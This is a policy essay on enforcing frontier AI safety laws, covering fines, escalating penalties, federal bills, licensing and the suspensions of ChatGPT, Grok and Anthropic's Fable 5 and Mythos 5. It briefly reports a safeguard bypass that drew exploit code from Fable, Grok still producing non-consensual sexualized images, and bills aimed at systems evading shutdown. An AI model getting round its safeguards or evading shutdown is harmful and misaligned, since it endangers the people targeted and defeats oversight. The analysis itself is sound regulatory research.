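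On July 12, when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose 1.8%, adding about $10 billion to the company's value. The rise is weak evidence that the penalty was too small, though many critics took it as proof. Facebook had warned investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of the cost, and the news removed the risk of something worse. Investors had reacted much more strongly to the scandal itself. In March 2018, the shares fell almost 7% on the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, though they recovered within two months.

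Facebook had paid no fine in 2012, so its case is evidence that an order can fail even when a company knows that breaking it could lead to fines, rather than evidence that a fine can fail. Whether the $5 billion penalty worked depends on what the company did afterwards. In May 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the new order as well, citing gaps that an outside assessor had found in its privacy program. The FTC proposed barring Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta rejected the accusation and challenged the FTC's authority in court.

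### Boeing's broken agreement

Boeing, by contrast, had already paid a criminal fine when prosecutors found that it had broken its agreement with them. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it the same day. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the department alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to the 737 MAX's flight-control system.

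Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of that was compensation for airlines and $500 million was compensation for the victims' families. Prosecutors calculated the fine, $243.6 million, from what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. In May, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.

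In May 2025 the department, under a new administration, settled for less. It agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a mix of fines, compensation and spending on safety and quality. About $444.5 million was for the victims' families, according to Hoodline's *Boeing Crash Families Shot Down as Appeals Court Slams Door on Case* (2026), and $455 million was for Boeing's own improvements. The new fine was another $243.6 million, about 32 hours of Boeing's 2024 revenue.

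The two fines totaled twice what Boeing had saved, which the department described as the legal maximum, though the families disputed the calculation. Even a fine of that size would deter a purely profit-driven company only if the chance of punishment were above one in two. Boeing lost far more from the grounding of the aircraft and later production limits than from the fines.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, but his opinion, *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), strongly criticized the agreement. Under it, Boeing would no longer have an independent monitor and could choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor agreed with the families that this failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He also called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing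 had already admitted every element of the crime. But he held that a judge can't block a dismissal just because he disagrees with the prosecutors. The appeals court rejected the families' petitions in March 2026 and declined to rehear them in May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

Boeing broke one leniency agreement and received another, this time without a pending charge, although the Justice Department's 2022 policy said it generally disfavored repeated agreements with the same company. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, had also warned that "times have changed" for companies that still saw criminal settlements as a cost of doing business. A company that watched the Boeing case would have good reason to doubt such warnings.

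### Shareholders pay, managers decide

A company's managers choose whether to take a risk, but its shareholders pay most of the fine. The deterrence formula doesn't account for this because it treats the company as a single decision-maker.

In the earlier example, a developer could gain $115 million by skipping its three-week test, and an expected EU penalty of $120 million was just enough to deter it. Suppose the manager in charge will receive a $1 million bonus for releasing the model on time and owns 0.05% of the shares. Her part of the expected penalty is $60,000 and her part of the company's gain is about the same, so skipping the test still leaves her almost $1 million ahead. The company's expected penalty would have to exceed $2.1 billion for her shareholding alone to deter her.

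Delay makes the problem worse. The FTC penalized Facebook more than six years after the company removed its privacy notice. By the time a company is fined, a manager may have spent the bonus and moved to a competitor, and many of the shareholders who benefited may have sold their shares to people who now bear the cost.

Managers sometimes lose their jobs or money when their company breaks the law. Shirley cites a 2019 study by Garrett and colleagues which found that chief executives were more likely to leave in the year their company was prosecuted, but found no evidence that they took pay cuts. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. Mark Zuckerberg owned roughly an eighth of Facebook, so his share of its $5 billion penalty was about $600 million, but the other shareholders couldn't remove him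 because he controlled a majority of the votes.

### Making managers answer for the risk

The strongest evidence for personal liability comes from cartels. Werden and colleagues credit prison sentences with ending recidivism in the United States, where courts imprisoned 149 people for price-fixing from July 1999 to 2011. Members of several international cartels told investigators that they had kept their schemes out of the country because they feared jail. This is unusually direct evidence of deterrence, but it was reported by officials defending their own policy. Higher fines and a revised leniency program, which encouraged cartel members to report one another, may also have contributed.

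Safety decisions are harder to prosecute than price-fixing. People who meet secretly to fix prices usually know they are breaking the law, and investigators can identify who attended. The decision to release an AI model may involve dozens of people, each of whom saw only part of the evidence. Prosecutors had similar trouble at Boeing. The only person they tried over the 737 MAX was a technical pilot, whom the jury acquitted after he argued that he was a scapegoat for failures across the company.

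The threat of prison could also harm safety. Employees might avoid writing down their doubts about a model, or refuse jobs that require them to approve its release. A law can limit this by punishing people for lying or knowingly ignoring a required safeguard, but not for honest mistakes.

Recovering bonuses is a milder remedy. Monaco asked prosecutors to consider whether a company recovers pay from the people responsible, so that shareholders bear less of the burden. In 2023, the department began a pilot program that let a company keep the pay it recovered and reduced its fine by the same amount.

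But a board may be reluctant to pursue its own colleagues, and suing a former employee is slow and expensive. Wells Fargo's board recovered tens of millions of dollars from two executives over its fake-accounts scandal, but only once the scandal was public. AI developers could take back pay more easily than most companies because they pay employees partly in shares that vest over several years. If the contract allows it, canceling unvested shares is simpler than recovering money already paid.

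Shareholders can also sue managers on the company's behalf. Meta's shareholders did so, alleging among other things that the board had agreed to a larger FTC penalty to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants settled on the second day of trial in July 2025, so the court never ruled on the claim. Such lawsuits often cost managers little, because companies usually buy insurance that covers their directors.

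The three state AI laws fine the developer, not its managers. A legislature could change this by requiring a named executive to certify, before each release, that the developer had run every test its safety framework promised. Facebook's 2019 settlement similarly required Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy program, and a false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties against him personally. Proving that an executive signed a false statement is easier than proving who was responsible for a careless decision, but a certificate would mean little if the framework was vague.

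## Fines that rise with repetition and delay

A legislature can respond to companies that pay a fine and offend again by charging them more the next time. It can also increase the fine for each day a violation lasts, or tie it to the company's turnover or its gain from the violation. Under these methods, the penalty stays small if a company corrects a mistake quickly and grows if it doesn't.

### Three ways to raise a fine

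Suppose a law sets one cap, A, for a first violation and a higher cap, B, for each later one. A company that commits n violations then owes at most

A + (n − 1) × B

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so ten violations cost up to $28 million, compared with $10 million in California. In the earlier example, a developer gained $5.8 million by skipping a three-week test if the delay would only have postponed its revenue, and $115 million if it would have lost that revenue for good. New York would have to prove three violations to outweigh the smaller gain and 39 to match the larger one.

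Even the higher cap can fail to keep up with a company's revenue. At Anthropic's recent growth rate, a $3 million fine would be a quarter as large, relative to revenue, as a $1 million fine a year earlier.

A daily penalty grows with time instead. If the rate is r dollars a day and the violation lasts t days, the fine is r × t. With a probability p of punishment, the expected penalty outweighs a one-time gain g once

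t > g / (p × r)

A legislature can also set the fine as a share of turnover, s × T, or as a multiple of the gain, m × g. With a multiple of the gain, the expected penalty is p × m × g, which exceeds g whenever m is greater than 1/p, however large the gain is. A fine of four times the gain therefore deters a purely profit-driven company whenever the chance of punishment is above one in four.

A court has to measure the gain, which is difficult. The figures of $5.8 million and $115 million are for the same three-week delay and differ only in the assumption about whether customers would have waited. Turnover is much easier to establish because it appears in the company's accounts, but it does not measure how much a particular violation was worth.

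### How long a daily penalty must run

The table applies the daily formula to the skipped test, assuming that punishment is certain. It rounds the number of days up.

| Daily penalty | Days to cover a $5.8 million gain | Days to cover a $115 million gain | Total after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5,800 | 115,000 | $21,000 |
| $100,000 | 58 | 1,150 | $2.1 million |
| $250,000 | 24 | 460 | $5.25 million |
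| $1 million | 6 | 115 | $21 million |
| $2 million | 3 | 58 | $42 million |
| $10 million | 1 | 12 | $210 million |
| $20 million | 1 | 6 | $420 million |

If the chance of punishment is one in ten, a violation has to last ten times as long before the expected penalty equals the gain. At $1 million a day, that takes 58 days for the smaller gain and more than three years for the larger one.

The last column matters because a company can stop daily penalties from accumulating by complying late. The developer could release its model on time, run the test afterwards and owe 21 days of penalties. At $1 million a day, those penalties are enough to deter it if the delay would only have postponed its revenue, but not if a rival would have taken its customers. A court might also decide that a developer that promised to test before release broke its promise on a single day, so there is no continuing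 violation to penalize. Daily penalties work best for duties that a company can still perform late, such as filing a report, hiring an auditor or obeying an order.

Some violations earn money for as long as they last. The new model in the example brings in about $5.5 million of extra profit a day. If the developer keeps selling it in defiance of an order, the profit grows along with the fine, so waiting longer doesn't help the regulator. To deter this, the daily fine has to exceed the daily profit divided by the probability of punishment. A fine of $20 million a day is enough if that probability is above about 27%, and $10 million is enough if it is above 55%. At $2 million a day, the developer's profit exceeds the fine however long the violation lasts.

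### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator also has to decide when to use its harsher penalties. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known answer, an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base by trying to persuade the company to comply, and most cases should end there. If the company refuses, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's license and finally its permanent loss. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

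Ayres and Braithwaite started from the fact that companies obey the law for different reasons and a regulator can't tell in advance what motivates a given company. Punishing every company immediately wastes money and alienates those that would have complied willingly, but companies that care only about profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades. If the regulator starts gently and escalates when a company refuses to comply, it can learn what motivates each company from how it responds. The threat of a severe final sanction gives even a cynical company a reason to comply while the penalties are still mild, provided it believes the regulator would use that sanction.

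A regulator also needs penalties between sending a letter and closing a company, because it will rarely want to close a company over a late report. Under SB 53, California has a middle step but nothing stronger, since its only formal sanction against a developer is a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), objected that escalating step by step may be wrong when the risk is catastrophic, and that a regulator may need to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. They added that moving back down is hard, because punishment can damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. Defenders of the pyramid reply that starting at the bottom is a presumption that a regulator can set aside when the danger is serious enough. That is reasonable, but someone must then judge the danger before knowing how the company will respond,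 which is the hardest part for an untested AI model.

A second criticism is that persuasion takes time, and a well-advised company can prolong it. If a developer replaces its models every six months, a regulator that spends four months on meetings and letters may be ready to fine it just as the model is going out of use. Deadlines for each step would limit the delay.

Other critics object that two companies can commit the same violation and pay different amounts because one seemed more cooperative. The pyramid's defenders can answer that what a company does after a warning is a fair reason to treat it differently. But regulators should look at whether the company fixed the problem, since any large developer can easily sound cooperative.

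Frontier AI suits the pyramid in one respect because it has only a handful of developers. A regulator has to deal with a company repeatedly to know how it responds, which is difficult with thousands of small factories.

### Escalating fines for air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies enforce air pollution rules in a way that resembles the pyramid. They treat each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator", a status for plants with serious or repeated violations. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much this escalation achieves.

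An earlier working paper, also called *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2018), gives the example of a large Texas oil refinery. In 2011, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak made the refinery a high priority violator. That status doubled its fine for a minor release in 2012, of a kind it had also had before the leak. The refinery left the status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution controls.

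The working paper's averages show how steeply the pressure rises:

| Per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance that the plant invests in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

Blundell and colleagues modeled each plant and its regulator as players in a game that repeats every quarter. The regulator decides whether to inspect the plant and how much to fine it, depending on its record. A plant in violation then decides whether to invest in pollution control, weighing the cost against the inspections, fines and burdens of violator status it would otherwise face in later quarters. The researchers inferred these costs from what plants actually did, using about 2.3 million quarterly records on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013.

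In the version of the model that gives every plant the same costs, high priority status was as burdensome as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter, and a new investment was as costly as a $480,000 fine. Including the average fine, a plant that remained a high priority violator bore about $19,000 a quarter, which would take a little over six years to add up to $480,000. The fines could still persuade plants to invest because a high priority violator kept that status until it invested, so the pressure continued like a daily penalty with a low rate and no end date.

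The researchers then simulated what would happen if fines stopped rising with a plant's status. If regulators collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would increase by 164%. If they instead raised fines enough to keep pollution constant, total fines would increase by 519%. The working paper, whose estimates differ slightly, suggests that with total fines unchanged, the share of plants in high priority status would rise from 1.3% to 30%, and that regulators would have to inspect more than twice as often.

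Escalating fines work because plants differ in how much compliance costs them, and regulators can't observe those costs. Plants that can fix a problem cheaply tend to do so while fines are low, so regulators can save their heaviest fines for those that still don't comply.

These results come from a simulation, since no group of plants faced flat fines, and they depend heavily on how much plants differ. When the working paper assumed the same costs for every plant, the share in high priority status rose to only 4.8% instead of 30%. The model also assumes that plants correctly predict how regulators will treat them. Air polluters could learn this from decades of enforcement, but no AI developer has yet been fined under the new laws.

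The working paper also found that a steeper scale, with doubled fines for high priority violators, reduced pollution damage by only about 3%. Moving from flat fines to rising ones therefore mattered far more than raising the top of an already steep scale. Fines under state AI laws are at the flat end of that range, so these laws may gain more from escalation than the EPA would from a steeper scale.

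### The federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed at least six measures with daily penalties for AI developers, and none has become law. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor.

| Measure | Penalty per day | Main violations covered | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
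| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million; up to $20 million for defying an emergency order | Failing to keep the ability to shut a system down or to report incidents | Introduced July 23, 2026; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $10 million per violation for defying an emergency order; $10,000 for operating without a filing | Breaking duties on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Introduced July 23, 2026; revised outline in November, without new text |
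| Great American AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Similar duties to the FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million | Refusing federal testing, or deploying a model without it | Referred to a Senate committee September 29, 2025 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | At least $100,000 | Releasing a model without giving the National Security Agency 21 days' access first | Introduced in 2026, with no cosponsors |
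| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation | Breaking standards overseen by a new AI Safety Board | Introduced September 24, 2026; no committee vote scheduled by October 8 |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the highest rate, $20 million, which is about 18% of OpenAI's average daily revenue in the third quarter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) gives examples of events that could lead to a shutdown order, such as a system evading shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI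 disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a pyramid. The bill sets fines of $10,000, $1 million and $10 million a day for increasingly serious violations. Anyone who willfully defies an emergency order, or directs others to do so, could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would put the managers who make the decision at risk as well as the shareholders.

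However, the bill would give a regulator little power beyond making requests when a developer has weak safeguards but poses no imminent danger. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. A developer could owe $1 million a day for refusing the verifier access or for failing to describe how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations. But the bill sets no specific penalty for responding inadequately, unless the developer also breaks its own safety framework. The government's main remedy would be an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

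A developer that withheld a risk assessment for a year would face a maximum penalty of probably $1 million under SB 53, but $365 million under the FRONTIER Act, which counts each day as a separate violation. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that the Great American AI Act draft may be less stringent than the state laws, because the state laws don't clearly limit the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. This seems doubtful, since SB 53's penalty section doesn't count each day separately.

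The larger federal penalties might replace the state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline in November that would preserve more protective state laws.

Two of the bills set a minimum fine rather than a maximum. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarizes, a judge couldn't reduce the fine below $1 million a day. That removes one way for a large company to negotiate a token penalty. But the bill applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company with $50 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after 50 days.

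The minimum fine in the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) is weaker than it looks, because the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over for testing before suing, and a company that complied would pay nothing. In the meantime, the developer in the example would have made about $38 million in extra profit, though withdrawing the model would annoy its customers. The bill has also attracted little support so far, since PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists no cosponsors.

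The Schatz–Warner bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). At the bill's maximum fine of $250,000 a day, a single violation lasting three weeks would cost $5.25 million, slightly less than the smaller gain in the example.

### Where escalation fails

Escalating penalties are deliberately light for first offenses. Blundell and colleagues describe the EPA's system as deterring one-time violations too weakly in order to discourage repeated ones. This makes sense for a plant whose excess emissions on any one day do limited harm, but not for a developer whose first serious violation could cause a catastrophe.

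Suppose that each skipped test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster and that regulators catch one such violation in five. On average, the developer will have committed five violations by the time it pays its first fine and ten by the time it pays a second, higher one. Ten violations have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one disaster. To prevent this, the starting penalty has to depend on how much harm the violation could do as well as on the company's record.

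A company with ten undetected violations still has a clean record, so it pays the first-time rate when a regulator catches it. Daily penalties accumulate while a violation stays hidden, but this can discourage a company from confessing. At $1 million a day, a developer that has concealed a violation for 100 days could owe $100 million if it reports itself. If it stays silent for another 100 days and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. Confessing would be cheaper only if the law cut the fine by more than 80% for companies that come forward.

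The FRONTIER Act would make some violations harder to hide. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. A developer that left 80 incidents unreported for 30 days each could owe up to $2.4 billion. But the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns enough to believe that one has occurred. OpenAI says it reached that point days after the Hugging Face attack, so it would have owed nothing for those days.

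Escalation also fails if regulators never impose the highest penalties. A developer that expects to negotiate its way out of a $20 million daily penalty will compare its profit with the likely settlement. If other companies have ignored orders for months and then settled for a few million dollars, the developer has good reason to expect the same.

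## Suspending a model or a licence

In the earlier example, a developer that defied a $2 million daily fine still profited because its new model earned $5.5 million a day. A suspension takes away the $5.5 million. If a product earns v dollars of profit a day and an order keeps it off the market for t days, the company loses v × t. Legislatures don't have to set or update that amount. It increases as the company grows, and it stops accumulating once the company complies and the regulator lifts the order.

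In the deterrence formula, this loss takes the place of the fine. With a gain of g and a probability p of punishment, the company will obey when

p × v × t > g

### What a suspension costs

The developer in the example has OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion a quarter, or $109 million a day. If an order withdraws only the new model, customers fall back on older ones and the developer loses $5.5 million a day. If the order covers every model, the developer loses about $54 million a day if it can avoid computing and other costs, which equal half its revenue, and $109 million if it still has to pay them. The higher figure may be more realistic, because developers sign long contracts for computing power.

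| What the order stops | Loss per day | Time to lose $1 million | Time to lose $3 million | Time to lose $1.2 billion (EU cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model only | $5.5 million | 4.4 hours | 13 hours | 218 days |
| All models, if the developer saves its running costs | $54 million | 27 minutes | 80 minutes | 22 days |
| All models, if it still pays those costs | $109 million | 13 minutes | 40 minutes | 11 days |

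Losing one new model for an afternoon would therefore cost this developer about as much as California's maximum fine for a violation. A week without sales would have cost Anthropic about $107 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.3 billion a year later.

A suspension also means the court doesn't have to measure the company's gain. Suppose a regulator discovers that the developer skipped its three-week test, and withdraws the model until the developer has run it. If customers won't wait, three weeks off the market cost the developer about $115 million, the same amount it gained by skipping the test. If they will wait, the loss and the gain both fall to about $5.8 million.

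But this order only takes back the gain. If the regulator catches one violation in five, the developer can still expect to profit from skipping the test. To deter it, the regulator would have to keep the model off the market for more than 15 weeks or suspend other products too. Withdrawing every model for three weeks would cost the developer $1.1 billion, enough to deter it if the chance of being caught is above about one in ten. A regulator that always lifts a suspension as soon as the company complies gives up much of its power to deter.

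### Four orders and who can give them

Regulators in other industries use several kinds of suspension, which differ mainly in how much of the business they leave alone.

| Order | What the company can still do | Who can give it to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a release | Sell everything already on the market | No one under a specific statute; US officials have made requests, with export controls as the threat |
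| Withdraw a model | Sell its other models and continue its research | The European Commission, under Article 93 of the AI Act; the US Commerce Department has used export controls |
| Limit growth | Serve its existing customers | No one under a specific statute |
| Revoke a license | Only business that needs no license | No one, because developers don't hold licenses |

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making a request, the Commission can open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

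If a provider refuses the request, the act's main response is a fine under the same 3% cap. If the developer in the example earned a quarter of its $54 million daily profit in the EU, it could defy a request to withdraw all its models and earn back a $1.2 billion fine in about three months. The Commission could presumably fine it again, and European businesses might not want to buy models that the Commission had told the developer to withdraw. Still, the EU's power to suspend a model partly depends on the capped fine that it is supposed to improve on.

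### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing was a prominent idea in the early debate on regulating frontier AI. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out what such a system would need. Regulators would have to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and make them comply. To enforce compliance, the paper considered letting a supervisory authority penalize developers, or requiring a licence to deploy frontier models and potentially to develop them. It warned against stifling innovation, but also against moving too slowly to keep up with AI. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind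 and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim.

If the regulator does nothing, a developer can release its model under the state AI laws but not under a licensing law. The state laws stop a release only if someone discovers a violation and takes the developer to court. A licensing law requires the developer to show that it meets the standard before release, so the chance of detection matters much less at that stage.

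But licensing makes careful developers wait too. If a licence review delayed the example's new model by 30 days and customers wouldn't wait, it would cost the developer $165 million, even if the model was safe. A large company can absorb that loss more easily than a new competitor, so licensing may protect the companies that are already ahead. Regulators in 2023 also had no agreed tests for models to pass. None of the four frontier AI laws adopted licensing.

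### The blocks on ChatGPT and Grok

Italy was the first Western country to block a leading chatbot. On March 30, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. A breach ten days earlier had exposed some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy the next day.

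In April, the Garante published a list of changes that would let the service return. OpenAI restored it on April 28, after publishing a fuller privacy notice and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. It also began asking Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. A system for verifying ages was to come later.

The block produced visible changes in four weeks. The Garante didn't impose its €15 million fine until December 2024, 20 months after those changes, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

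Lost profit in Italy can't explain why OpenAI acted so quickly. The company said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of only about €750,000. OpenAI had more reason to worry about the rest of Europe, where privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the block. An order from one small market can put more pressure on a developer than v × t implies if other countries may copy it.

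The blocks on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also came from countries outside its main markets. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to undress them. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within the week. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On January 14, it said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

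The Philippines lifted its block on January 21 and Malaysia on January 23. Indonesia followed on February 1 but warned that it could block Grok again. It is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed to the fix, because Britain, California and the EU all opened investigations in January. The fix was also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok soon afterwards could still get sexualized pictures of people, even when they told it that the people hadn't consented.

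### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States took a frontier model off the market in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

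At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer who sued the government. The department's letter also threatened criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, 2026). The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

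The stated reason for the order was national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

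The two sides disagreed about how serious the technique was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the technique from attackers.

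The government's argument about the model was stronger than its argument about this one demonstration. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out, Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release publicly. Fable was the same model with safeguards added, so an easy way to bypass them would have been serious. Whether the Amazon technique was a step toward such a bypass is a technical question, and the letter gave no specific details that outsiders could check.

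The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again without a license, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he did so after Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The department lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

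By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, rapid notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it isn't clear how many resulted from the suspension.

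Public figures don't show how much the order cost Anthropic. It could still sell its other models, and customers had been using Fable for only three days. If the new models would have added 10% to Anthropic's average revenue in the following quarter, and half of the added revenue would have been profit, 18 days offline cost it about $166 million. California would have to win the maximum fine for 166 violations to collect as much.

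### The charge of de facto licensing

No US statute requires a license to release an AI model. Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The administration had considered a 90-day review period but cut it to 30 days after companies objected, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Under the executive order's own terms, nothing in the part on voluntary review authorized mandatory licensing.

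The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a specific company that it now needs a license to export a specific item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited both a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a section of the export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that this section deals with use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

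The main legal doubt is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it. But Fable's users never see its weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law already covered remote access.

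No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose legal software depended on Anthropic's models, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). Export control law also rules out the usual form of court review for such decisions, according to Lawfare, though plaintiffs can still argue that an agency exceeded its legal authority. An 18-day suspension can achieve its purpose before a court considers the complaint.

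The order also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the government now decides which models developers may release, to whom and when, and that the review is voluntary in name only. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) similarly describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

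This resembles the case of the paper mills, where one company's fine changed how its neighbors behaved. But the mills knew the pollution limit, while AI developers had no published standard to meet. OpenAI could learn from Anthropic's experience that it should agree to officials' requests, but not how safe a model has to be. The government finalized its framework in August without publishing it, and in October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

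### Banks, aircraft and reactors

Regulators of older industries have kept suspensions and growth limits in place for much longer.

| Company | Order | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Electric | Shut both reactors at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant | March 31, 1987 | Restarted one at a time in 1989 |
| Wells Fargo | Keep total assets below their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion | February 2, 2018 | June 3, 2025 |
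| Boeing | Build no more than 38 of its 737 MAX airliners a month | January 24, 2024 | Limit raised to 42 in October 2025 |
| TD Bank | Keep the assets of its two US retail banks below $434 billion | October 10, 2024 | No fixed date |

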